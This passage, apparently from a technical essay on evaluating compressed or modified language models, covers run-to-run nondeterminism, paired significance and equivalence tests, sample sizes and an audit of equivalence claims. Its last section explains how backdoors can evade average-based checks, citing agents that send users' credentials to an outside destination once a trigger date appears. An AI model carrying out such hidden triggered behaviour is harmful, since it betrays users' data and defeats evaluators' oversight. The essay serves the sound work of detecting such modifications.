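| Same model, an older type of GPU | 2.7% |
| Same model, another inference engine | 2.8% |
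| 8-bit weights | 4.5% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 7.5% |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in all four repeats. If someone tested the copy with 8-bit weights on a different GPU from the original, they would find a flip rate of several percent, and the GPU difference could cause a large part of it. Kübler and colleagues criticise Dutta and colleagues for overlooking this.

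The baseline mismatch between repeat runs depends on the test and the set-up. On MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, one 8-bit copy tested by Dutta and colleagues had only 0.6% flips, so their repeat-run mismatch on that test was probably even smaller.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which eight numbers have 102 different sums, depending on the order in which they are added.

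Thinking Machines Lab shows that running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which GPU core finishes first. The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. Outputs are often said to vary because a GPU adds its cores' results in whatever order they finish, but this explanation is mostly wrong for language models.

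The order of the additions changes with other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch and runs a small program, called a kernel, for each operation. When the batch is large, a kernel can have each core compute a whole sum. This would leave some cores idle in a small batch, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy server and a quiet one. The variation looks random to users because they can't see how busy the server is.

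*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which Qwen3 235B answered one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 distinct outputs. Some of these outputs may differ by only one word, but a comparison of whole texts would still count them as mismatches.

Batch-invariant kernels remove this source of variation by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are slower because they can't always use the fastest way of dividing the work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an inference engine that offers them as an option, with most slowdowns between 25% and 45%. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these kernels guarantee identical results only when the model, software and device all stay the same. They can reduce the repeat-run mismatch to zero on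 one machine, but the original model's outputs may still differ between machines.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a point where two runs of the same model began to produce different text. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Both runs used greedy decoding, so the first chose "know" and the second chose "have".

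One study tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups each, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The widely used 16-bit format BF16 stores 7 bits of each number's fraction, while the 32-bit format stores 23, so BF16's rounding errors are much larger. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems differed at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format.

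The paper's summary gives "up to 9% variation in accuracy" for this model. This is the standard deviation of its scores across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. With a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst of the 12 scores must differ by at least 17.5 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gap was at least six problems. An evaluator who ran the original in the best set-up and an identical copy in the worst would report a serious loss of ability.

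A swing this large requires both long answers and a short test. On the larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 point. Two models that don't write out long reasoning had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9 points on AIME. The length of the reasoning model's answers also varied by an average of about 9,200 tokens per problem, so a comparison of response lengths requires its own baseline.

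Running the whole model in 32-bit precision nearly removes the variation but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than running fully in 32 bits, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. The method is useful for diagnosis, but a model that will be deployed at 16 bits still has to be tested at 16 bits to see how it will behave in use.

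### Random sampling

Random sampling makes repeated runs of the same model disagree much more often. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent runs differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5.

Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 exam questions at a temperature of 0.3, which they chose to produce about 20% flips per run. Their 4-bit copy, tested at the benchmark's usual temperature of zero, flipped 20.6% of answers on the same exam. Mild random sampling therefore changed about as many answers as 4-bit quantization did, though 5,604 questions had the same result in all ten runs.

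Fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, helps only partly. Many engines add a random amount to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. Two runs with the same seed add the same amounts, but a rounding error can still change which token is chosen when the top totals are nearly equal. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when a second machine checked an output using the same seed, which is enough for verification. Fewer would match if the second machine generated its own output instead of checking an existing one.

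Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy varied between set-ups even when they averaged many sampled runs. The reasoning model's average score on the 30 competition problems had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 points with 64. They attribute most of this variation to limited numerical precision. But sampling could also explain it, because 16 runs give only 480 answers, and chance alone can then produce a standard deviation of up to √(0.25/480), or 2.3 points. More runs reduce the variation from either cause.

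Bugs in sampling software can also cause differences. Karvonen and colleagues describe one in Anthropic's service that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Among other things, the model produced Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts. Someone comparing a local model with a hosted one during those weeks could have mistaken the bug's effects for a difference between the models.

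### Merging and converting files

Routine processing before a test, such as merging an adapter, can also change answers. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, the correction to each main weight matrix W is the product of two small matrices, B and A:

merged weights = W + s · BA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. Before merging, the software computes the effects of W and BA separately and adds the results. Merging adds the matrices once and rounds the sum to 16 bits, which can discard part of the adapter's change. The BF16 values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so if the adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the merged weight is still 1.

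In *Chinese Decision*, merging changed more than half as many top answers as the later 8-bit conversion did.

| Model size | Top answers changed by merging | Top answers changed between the merged model and its 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.68% | 1.08% |
| 2 billion | 0.66% | 1.00% |
| 4 billion | 0.45% | 0.81% |

An evaluator who compared the 8-bit copy with the unmerged original would therefore attribute some of merging's effect to quantization.

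Even the last column doesn't isolate the effect of quantization, because the merged models ran in the Transformers software library and the 8-bit copies ran in a different program, llama.cpp. A smaller test of the 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,200 decisions, measured the effects of the program and the number of bits separately. Switching programs at 16 bits changed about 10 answers, and so did going from 16 to 8 bits within llama.cpp. On this evidence, changing the program could account for as much of the 0.81% as rounding the weights.

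Padding, the filler that software adds to make inputs equally long, can change answers too. In another check, the three models answered 630 questions with and without padding. Padding changed 3, 5 and 7 of the top answers, respectively. That may overstate the usual effect, because the questions were unrelated to the texts supplied and many of the answers were close to ties.

Occasionally, switching to a different engine causes a large difference. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B, its average score was 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when they ran the same file in a different engine, which suggests a bug in the first one.

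### Prompts and scoring rules

To grade a worked solution, a program has to find the final answer in the text. A widely used evaluation package has two rules for doing this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The strict rule rejects an answer if the model writes a dollar sign before the number. Singh found that the strict rule discarded 617 of 1,000 solutions by Qwen2.5 1.5B. Switching to the flexible rule raised the model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

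Scoring both models by the same rule doesn't fully solve the problem. A fine-tuned copy that merely stopped writing dollar signs could gain tens of points under the strict rule without answering any more questions correctly.

Singh then changed other settings on the same unmodified model, using 200 GSM8K problems, and compared the results with the effect of quantization.

| What changed | Accuracy | Flips |
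|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference settings) | 57.5% | |
| Worked examples placed in separate messages | 51.5% | 24.0% |
| Chat formatting turned off | 47.5% | 32.0% |
| The package's default settings | 49.5% | 30.0% |
| Strict extraction rule | 12.0% | 45.5% |
| 4-bit quantization (average of ten copies) | | 28.7% |

Three of the four changes in settings flipped more answers than quantization did. The study was exploratory and tested one small model, and larger models may be less sensitive. Still, it shows that an unnoticed setting can easily affect a comparison more than the modification does, especially since the package automatically moves the worked examples into separate messages when chat formatting is on.

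### A baseline that doesn't fit

The results of Rababah and colleagues show signs of a mismatched baseline for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as well as for Mistral 7B. The 16-bit Llama model has a perplexity of 8.16 on WikiText-2, compared with 10.23 for the 8-bit copy and 10.24 for the 6-bit copy. Going from 16 to 8 bits apparently raised perplexity by 25%, while going from 8 to 6 bits, which makes the rounding roughly four times as coarse, raised it by only 0.1%.

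The same jump of 25% to 26% appears in all four of their models. The result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 can also be checked against outside measurements, because llama.cpp's developers tested the very similar Llama 3 8B on the same text. The table lists ratios of perplexities.

| Format | Rababah and colleagues, relative to their original | Rababah and colleagues, relative to their 8-bit copy | llama.cpp's developers, relative to their 8-bit copy |
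|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.259 | 1 | 1 |
| 6-bit | 1.264 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| 4-bit | 1.295 | 1.028 | 1.028 |
| 2-bit | 1.947 | 1.547 | 1.564 |

The two sets of measurements agree closely when both are taken relative to the 8-bit copy. The copies therefore look normal and the original is the outlier, probably because it ran in different software or with the text divided differently. This is an inference from the numbers, since Rababah and colleagues don't describe any such difference.

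Their accuracy results fit the same explanation. On science questions, the 8-bit copies differed from the originals by 10 to 17 points, and one copy was 10 points better. Going from 8 to 4 bits changed accuracy by less than 1 point in every model.

Rababah and colleagues also report that repeated runs gave identical results. That rules out random variation, but if the original and the copy were run in different software, repeating each run would reproduce the same mismatch. To detect it, an evaluator has to run the original in the software used for the copy.

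### How to measure repeat-run mismatch

1. Record everything that could affect the output: the model file, the software and its version, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size, the prompt template, the decoding settings and the scoring rule.
2. Choose the questions and the measures for the real comparison, and use the same ones here. A baseline from multiple-choice questions doesn't apply to long solutions.
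3. Run the original twice with identical settings and save every answer. The share that differs is the smallest repeat-run mismatch for this set-up. With batch-invariant kernels on one machine it should be zero, and any other result indicates a fault.
4. Run the original again under each condition that may vary in use, such as another batch size or type of GPU. Change one condition at a time, so that a large mismatch has an identifiable cause.
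5. Put the original through the copy's whole process except for the modification itself. To test an 8-bit llama.cpp file, for example, first convert the original to a 16-bit llama.cpp file and run that. The mismatch between this file and the 8-bit one isolates the rounding much better than a comparison across two programs.
6. If the models sample at random, run each several times. Compare the original's runs with one another, then with the copy's runs.
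7. Calculate the accuracy change and loss difference between the repeats as well, and report all the baselines beside the results for the copy.

The test needs enough questions to detect mismatch between repeat runs. If the true repeat-run mismatch is 1%, a test with 200 independent questions has a 13% chance of finding no changes. A statistical test can check whether the copy's mismatch exceeds the baseline by more than chance would explain.

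Evaluators also have to decide which conditions to include in the baseline. Karvonen and colleagues pool results from all the hardware they consider acceptable, so that a legitimate change of GPU doesn't raise an alarm. Pooling makes the check less sensitive. When they pooled two types of GPU for one Qwen3 model, they could still detect large deviations, but a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became harder to distinguish from normal variation.

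Subtracting the repeat-run mismatch from the modified copy's mismatch usually understates the modification's effect. For small, independent disturbances to single-token answers, the total mismatch is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared individual mismatches. If repeat runs differ on 3% of answers and the modification alone would change 4%, the total is about √(3² + 4²) = 5%, so subtraction would leave only 2% for the modification.

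## Testing whether a difference is real, or small enough to ignore

Suppose the original model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and a modified copy gets 780. An evaluator may want to know whether the copy is really worse or whether the gap is due to chance in which questions the test included. They may also want to know whether the true change is smaller than the equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still not matter. These questions need different tests, because failing to detect that the copy is worse does not show that it is equivalent.

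### Has the model got worse?

Only questions that flip between right and wrong affect the accuracy change. For example, the copy might get *b* = 70 questions wrong that the original got right, and *c* = 50 questions right that the original got wrong.

If the two models are equally accurate on questions of this kind, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The losses then behave like heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of at least *b* losses is

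p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In 120 tosses the average number of heads is 60, with a standard deviation of √120/2, or about 5.5. A fair coin gives 70 or more heads 4.1% of the time. By the common convention that anything below 5% is significant, this is evidence that the copy got worse, but only just. With 69 losses and 51 gains, p would be 6.0%.

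Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test. Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that two percentages measured on the same sample need their own test, and proposed the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c). His version treats gains and losses alike and gives a p-value of about 7% for 70 and 50. The one-sided version is more sensitive because it tests only for losses.

A p-value of 4.1% means that an equally good copy would do at least this badly in 4.1% of such tests, not that the copy has a 4.1% chance of being as good as the original. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so it overstates the evidence from twenty questions about one reading passage.

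Flips that would also occur between repeat runs add about equally to the gains and losses, so they make the test less sensitive but don't cause extra false alarms. However, a faulty engine or a badly fitting prompt template can lower the score by itself, and the test can't distinguish that drop from damage caused by the modification.

### What pairing adds

If the two models had answered different random samples of N questions, the standard error of the accuracy change would be about √(2A(1 − A)/N), where A is their accuracy. When they answer the same questions and are equally accurate, it is √(f/N), where f is the share of questions that flip. Treating paired results as independent therefore overstates the error by a factor of

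√(2A(1 − A)/f)

Kübler and colleagues take 50% accuracy and 10% flips as typical for compressed models. At those values, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large, or √(0.5/0.1), so an evaluator would need five times as many questions to reach the same precision. The mistake is easy to make because the evaluation package they build on prints a separate standard error for each model's score.

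In the 1,000-question example, with accuracy near 80% and 12% flips, the factor is 1.6. Someone who treated the runs as independent would calculate a p-value of about 14% instead of 4% and probably dismiss the fall as noise.

A given fall in accuracy is harder to detect when more answers flip. A 1,000-question test has an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 2.7 percentage points if 12% of answers flip, or 1.4 points if 3% flip.

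Since only flips matter, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They removed the exam questions on which the original had given the same result in all ten randomly sampled runs. This cut the test nearly in half but kept 86% of the flips in a 4-bit copy. The approach is sensible for someone who tests many compressed copies, but it assumes that the modification acts like noise. If a modification changed answers that the original gives reliably, the shortened test would miss those changes.

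### Results on real models

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to a suite of six benchmarks, which raises the question of how to combine them. They used three methods:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks and treats them as one large test.
- The max drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of a fall and uses simulation to check whether chance would often produce one that strong.
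- Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks.

In simulations, the pooled test worked best when the damage affected every benchmark, and the max drop test worked best when it affected only one. The researchers flag a copy if any of the three p-values is below 5%. That rule could in principle raise the false-alarm rate to 15%, though it was lower in their simulations.

The 8-bit cache copies keep the original weights but store and process the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits.

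| Model and change | Accuracy change (points) | Flips | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, four changes that should be harmless | +0.01 to +0.14 | 1.3% to 2.8% | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit floating point | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
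| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

The test flagged none of the four harmless changes, which were repeat runs of the unmodified original, but it flagged drops of well under one point that many people would have called negligible.

The last row is the basis for the researchers' claim that they can "confidently" attribute a fall of 0.3% to real degradation. Out of 20,282 questions, the copy got 453 wrong that the original got right, and 395 right that the original got wrong. This evidence is weaker than "confidently" suggests. Fisher's method gave a p-value of 0.076, which isn't significant, and the researchers tested 13 modified copies. Even if all 13 had been as good as their originals, there would have been about an even chance that at least one pooled p-value fell below 5%. The evidence for the falls of 0.61 and 0.79 points is much stronger, since chance would produce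 either of them less than once in 50,000 tests.

The rule also flags the 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights, whose overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. On the science questions in GPQA, it got 17 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 4 right that the original had missed. This could be damage to one area of knowledge or a chance result among many comparisons. An evaluator could find out which by testing the modified model on new science questions.

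### Do flips need a significance test?

Kübler and colleagues object to the way Dutta and colleagues use flips as evidence of damage. They argue that flips also occur when nobody has modified the model, and that Dutta and colleagues give no way to tell whether a flip rate is statistically meaningful. They also call it arbitrary to treat accuracy changes of up to 2% as negligible.

The table supports their view of fixed thresholds. They take two rules from the earlier paper: a fall in accuracy of more than 2 points indicates damage, and so do flips of 5% or more. The 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights and activations passes both rules despite a clear loss of accuracy. The 8-bit floating-point copy of the smaller model fails the flip rule with no loss of accuracy, and its flip rate is almost the same as that of the 8-bit cache copy, which did get worse.

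The point about unmodified models applies less to multiple-choice tests, which made up most of Dutta and colleagues' main comparison. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on competition mathematics, where the model writes out a solution, and none were on the 12,032 exam questions in MMLU-Pro. Changing the type of GPU flipped 1.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 4-bit quantization flipped 10.3%, so most of the 4-bit copy's flips can't be repeat-run noise.

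An evaluator can test whether the copy differs from the original more than the original differs from itself. This takes three sets of answers: the original's first run, a repeat run under the conditions that may vary in use, and the copy's run. Kübler and colleagues write that there is no principled way to state a null hypothesis about flips, because some always occur. Here, the null hypothesis is that the modification has no effect, so the copy's run is just another repeat run. If only one of the two later runs differs from the first on a question, it is then equally likely to be either one, so the evaluator can again test the counts as fair coin tosses.

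For example, the copy might differ from the first run on 45 of 1,000 questions and the repeat run on 20, with 10 questions in common. Only the copy differs on 35 questions, and only the repeat run differs on 10. If a fair coin decided each of these questions, a split at least this favourable to the repeat run would occur about once in 8,000 tries. The same method works for prediction mismatch and doesn't require correct answers.

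A significant excess of flips doesn't mean that the copy is worse, so this test complements McNemar's. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.54 for a copy that loses 60 correct answers and gains 60 others.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can easily give a non-significant result even when the difference is real. Suppose that, on 100 questions, a modified model gets 9 wrong that the original got right, and 5 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy falls by 4 points, but the p-value is 0.21, so the difference is not significant. The 90% confidence interval for the accuracy change runs from a fall of about 10 points to a gain of about 2, so the test was too small to rule out serious damage.

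To show equivalence, the evaluator starts by assuming that the models differ by at least the margin m, rather than that they are the same, and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject this assumption. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One test has the null hypothesis that accuracy fell by m or more, and the other that it rose by m or more. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the change is smaller than m in either direction.

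This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is approximately

accuracy change ± 1.645 · √(f/N)

It is a 90% interval rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at its own end.

A copy can pass both the degradation and equivalence tests, fail both, or pass only one. The table uses a margin of 2 points. The row with 25,282 questions is for the copy of Llama 3.1 8B with an 8-bit cache, and the other rows are invented.

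| Questions | Lost, gained | Accuracy change (points) | 90% interval | Evidence that it got worse? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60, 60 | 0 | −1.8 to +1.8 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 70, 50 | −2.0 | −3.8 to −0.2 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 9, 5 | −4.0 | −10.1 to +2.1 | No | No |
| 25,282 | 1,241, 1,042 | −0.8 | −1.1 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |

The last copy almost certainly got worse, but by less than 2 points. Whether that drop is acceptable depends on the margin, and more data wouldn't change the conclusion much. For the 100-question test, only more data would settle the result.

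Most published comparisons are inconclusive, like the 100-question row. In the public records that Singh collected, 69% of the volunteers' results and 78% of the vendor's showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Only 121 of the 1,707 results showed equivalence. The counts imply that 11 of those 121 also showed a significant difference, like the last row of the table.

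The copy in the table's first row passes even though 12% of its answers flipped. Someone who needs a copy to give the same answers as the original should instead set a margin for prediction mismatch and check that the upper confidence limit lies below it. If 10 of 1,000 answers differ, the 95% upper limit is about 1.7%, so a copy with that result would meet a margin of 2% but not 1%.

The approach extends to loss and other graded scores. Singh notes that the variance of the per-item score difference then replaces the flip rate in the formulas. For loss, an item should be a whole passage, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those produced by randomly swapping the models' labels.

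### How many questions a test needs

An evaluator can work out the size of an equivalence test in advance. Singh uses

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² · f/m²

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and 0.842 from an 80% chance of success. With a margin of 2 points and 12% flips, the median in Singh's records,

N = 6.18 × 0.12/0.02² ≈ 1,855 questions

The formula assumes that the two models are equally accurate. Singh says the result gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that truly equivalent models pass, but this is too optimistic. Each of the two tests has an 80% chance of succeeding on its own, and the copy has to pass both, which it does only about 60% of the time with 1,855 questions. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which increases the requirement to about 2,570 questions. The 1,855 figure is right for an evaluator who only needs to rule out a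 drop in accuracy, and so runs only one of the tests.

The table gives both figures for a 2-point margin, with the median flip rate for each benchmark in Singh's records.

| Benchmark | Median flips | Singh's requirement | For an 80% chance of passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (exams) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
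| All records | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because fewer of its answers flip. These figures are medians over particular sets of quantized models, so an evaluator testing a different kind of modification should measure the flip rate in a pilot run. Pairing also matters here. Singh calculates that an evaluator would need 1,855 questions when pairing the two runs, but 7,722 when treating them as independent.

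The number of questions needed rises quickly as the margin shrinks. By Singh's formula, at 12% flips, a 3-point margin requires 825 questions and a 1-point margin requires 7,420. A real difference also raises the number. If the copy is truly 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, the true difference is only 1 point from the margin, so the test again requires about 7,420 questions.

An evaluator who can't run that many questions can either choose a wider margin before the test, or report the accuracy change with its interval and not claim equivalence.

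### What published claims report

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent or nearly equivalent to its original. The claims came from research papers on compression methods, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Singh excluded one because the recorded quotation didn't appear in the source, which left 16.

None of the 16 stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original's score that the copy retained. None released the models' answers to individual questions for the tasks that supported its claim, though three did so for other tasks. Without those answers, outsiders can't count the flips or run a paired test.

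Singh couldn't judge whether the test was large enough for five claims, because they came with too little information or the wrong kind of score. For two of the most cited, the main evidence was a chart from which Singh couldn't extract numbers. Of the other 11 claims, ten had enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula. The exception was from the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010. That result depends on a flip rate that Singh had to estimate from other models.

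So the audit found poor reporting more often than small tests. Some of the ten might not meet the stricter requirement for passing both tests. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to estimate how common these practices are.

At one stage of the audit, Singh used the largest difference that each source had reported as that source's margin, which raised the count of undersized tests from one to five. A later correction reduced the count to four, and Singh published that figure before withdrawing the approach. Treating measured differences as if they were standards set beforehand had changed the verdict on several papers.

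Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should:

1. declare a margin
2. run the paired equivalence test at that margin
3. report the flips beside the accuracy change
4. give the number of questions used and the number required
5. release both models' answers to each question.

The last item needs little storage, since the answers to a few thousand questions take up a few megabytes. It is also the most useful, because a reader with the answers can do the second and third items without the developer's help. I would add a repeat run of the original. I would also add a full record of the settings, because a developer could follow all five steps and still compare two models that ran under different prompt templates.

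### Who should choose the margin

Singh uses 2 points throughout, as the margin people in the field implicitly accept. That is a reasonable default for an audit, but it has no specific justification for any given use. The right margin depends on how much harm an extra error does, which a statistical test can't determine.

The choice of margin should therefore belong to whoever is harmed by the errors or answers for them, such as the company deploying the model, the hospital using it or a regulator. The developer of the compressed copy can advise on what is achievable, but benefits from a wide margin. Whoever chooses the margin should write it down before seeing any results.

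A margin is easier to judge as a number of errors. If a company routes 1,000 emails a day, a 2-point margin allows up to 20 more misdirected emails a day, which staff might handle easily. But if a model detects 99% of medical emergencies, a copy that detects 97% is within the same margin and misses three times as many. Rare and serious errors should have their own margin, and the test needs enough of those cases to check it.

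The margin should also be wider than the harmless variation between runs. In Kübler and colleagues' repeats of an unmodified model, accuracy changed by up to 0.14 points, so some set-ups of the original would fail a margin of 0.1. Teams should compare each new version with the original. If a team compresses a model, fine-tunes it and then moves it to a new engine, and each version is within 2 points of the one before, the final version could be almost 6 points worse than the original.

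### The European code's comparison

The European code of practice uses this kind of comparison in its benchmark condition for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which may outscore its reference only within a negligible margin of error. The code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) does not quantify that margin or specify a statistical test.

The code requires developers to allow for measurement error and missing information by including a sufficiently wide safety margin. The benchmark runs must meet the code's standard of scientific rigour, which developers can show, among other ways listed in the glossary, with large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power. Developers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

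In practice the developer chooses the margin, even though it has lighter duties if the model qualifies. It avoids an external evaluation and needn't publish a summary of the model's risk report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. It still faces some oversight, because it must explain in the report why no external evaluator was needed, and the report goes to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

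The code addresses the risk that the new model may be more capable, and therefore more dangerous, so the test is whether the data rule out an increase larger than the margin. A non-significant increase on a small benchmark wouldn't show this, and the code's requirement for a safety margin seems to mean that such a result isn't enough. If both models score the same on 1,000 questions and 12% of the answers flip, the true score could still have risen by up to 1.8 points, at the usual 95% confidence. At that flip rate, a developer who set the margin at 1 point would need about 7,420 questions for an 80% chance of showing that an equally capable model meets it.

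## Why a targeted modification can leave all three measures near zero

Rounding a model's weights slightly disturbs its output on nearly every input, so a large enough test will detect the change. A targeted modification is meant to alter the model's behaviour on a narrow set of inputs and leave the rest alone. Its purpose may be innocent, such as updating the name of a company's chief executive, or it may be to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Either way, a modification that works as intended can leave the loss difference, the accuracy change and the prediction mismatch close to zero.

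The argument for this has four premises:

1. All three measures are averages over the test inputs.
2. The modification changes the model's behaviour on only a small share of inputs like those in the test. Here *e* stands for this share, not for the base of the natural logarithm.
3. On every other input, the modified model behaves like the original.
4. The evaluator doesn't know the trigger and draws the test inputs at random.

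### The limits that averaging sets

An answer that stays the same adds nothing to the mismatch and can't affect the accuracy. On average over inputs of this kind, therefore:

- mismatch ≤ *e*
- accuracy change, ignoring its sign, ≤ *e*
- loss difference = *e* × the average change in loss on the affected inputs

If a modification affects one question in 1,000, accuracy can't move by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if the model now gets all of those questions wrong.

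The loss difference has no fixed limit, because the loss on a single answer can rise indefinitely as its probability approaches zero. In practice, though, the difference usually stays small too. In the earlier example, an extra 5 nats on one token in 10,000 raised the average by only 0.0005 nats. Averaging dilutes the mean KL divergence in the same way.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a weak standard of concealment called statistic-access undetectability. A backdoor meets it if a tester who sees only averages, such as the expected loss, finds almost no difference between the backdoored model and an honestly trained one. The paper includes this standard mainly for completeness, since its results concern much stronger forms of concealment.

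### What a test without mismatches rules out

A test uses only a sample of the possible inputs, and that sample may include none that the modification affects. If each input independently has probability *e* of being affected, the probability that a test of *n* inputs includes no affected input is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 1,000 inputs miss them all | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
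|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose an evaluator tests *n* inputs and finds no mismatches. The largest true mismatch rate *e* that would still give this result 5% of the time solves (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes *e* roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). Zero mismatches in 10,000 inputs therefore limit *e* to about 0.03% with 95% confidence. A company that handles a million similar requests a day could still have about 300 mismatches.

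With only eight inputs, the limit is 31%. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a modified model that produced a hidden output when its trigger appeared. On eight reference prompts, the model's top next token still matched the original's at every position tested, with a mean KL divergence of 0.000015 nats.

The rule of three also requires independent inputs. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 12,000 trials in which two control models never took an unwanted action, and gets a limit of 0.025%. But the trials used only 1,000 distinct prompts, each given to both models three times at each of two sampling temperatures. For a behaviour that depends on the prompt, the number of independent inputs is closer to 1,000, which gives a limit of about 0.3%.

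In some tests, the feature that could trigger the modified behavior is the same in every input. For example, an evaluator might ask 10,000 different questions under one system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's message). If the trigger is something in the system prompt, the evaluator has tested only one case.

### The share depends on the inputs

The value of *e* depends on both the model and the inputs, so it can be close to zero in a test and close to 100% in use.

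Pallakonda and colleagues demonstrate this with agents that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. Their six modified agents behave normally until the date in the system prompt reaches a chosen year, 2026. They then carry out the user's request but also send the user's credentials to an outside destination. With greedy decoding, the agents did this on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests dated 2026, and on at most 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. Even a very precise measurement of mismatch on earlier dates would not show what such an agent does in 2026.

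The share of inputs affected in use can exceed the share affected in the test by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. If 2% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, the modification could affect all of them, so the limit on the affected share rises from 0.03% to about 2%. More test inputs from the same source won't lower it much.

The affected inputs may also be rare at first but become common once someone starts producing them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of ordinary applications, but a dishonest supplier could still sell applicants a small alteration that guarantees approval, such as a change in the last digits of the amount. Every buyer's application would then contain an alteration that almost never appears in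 ordinary ones.

### Changes that the score leaves out

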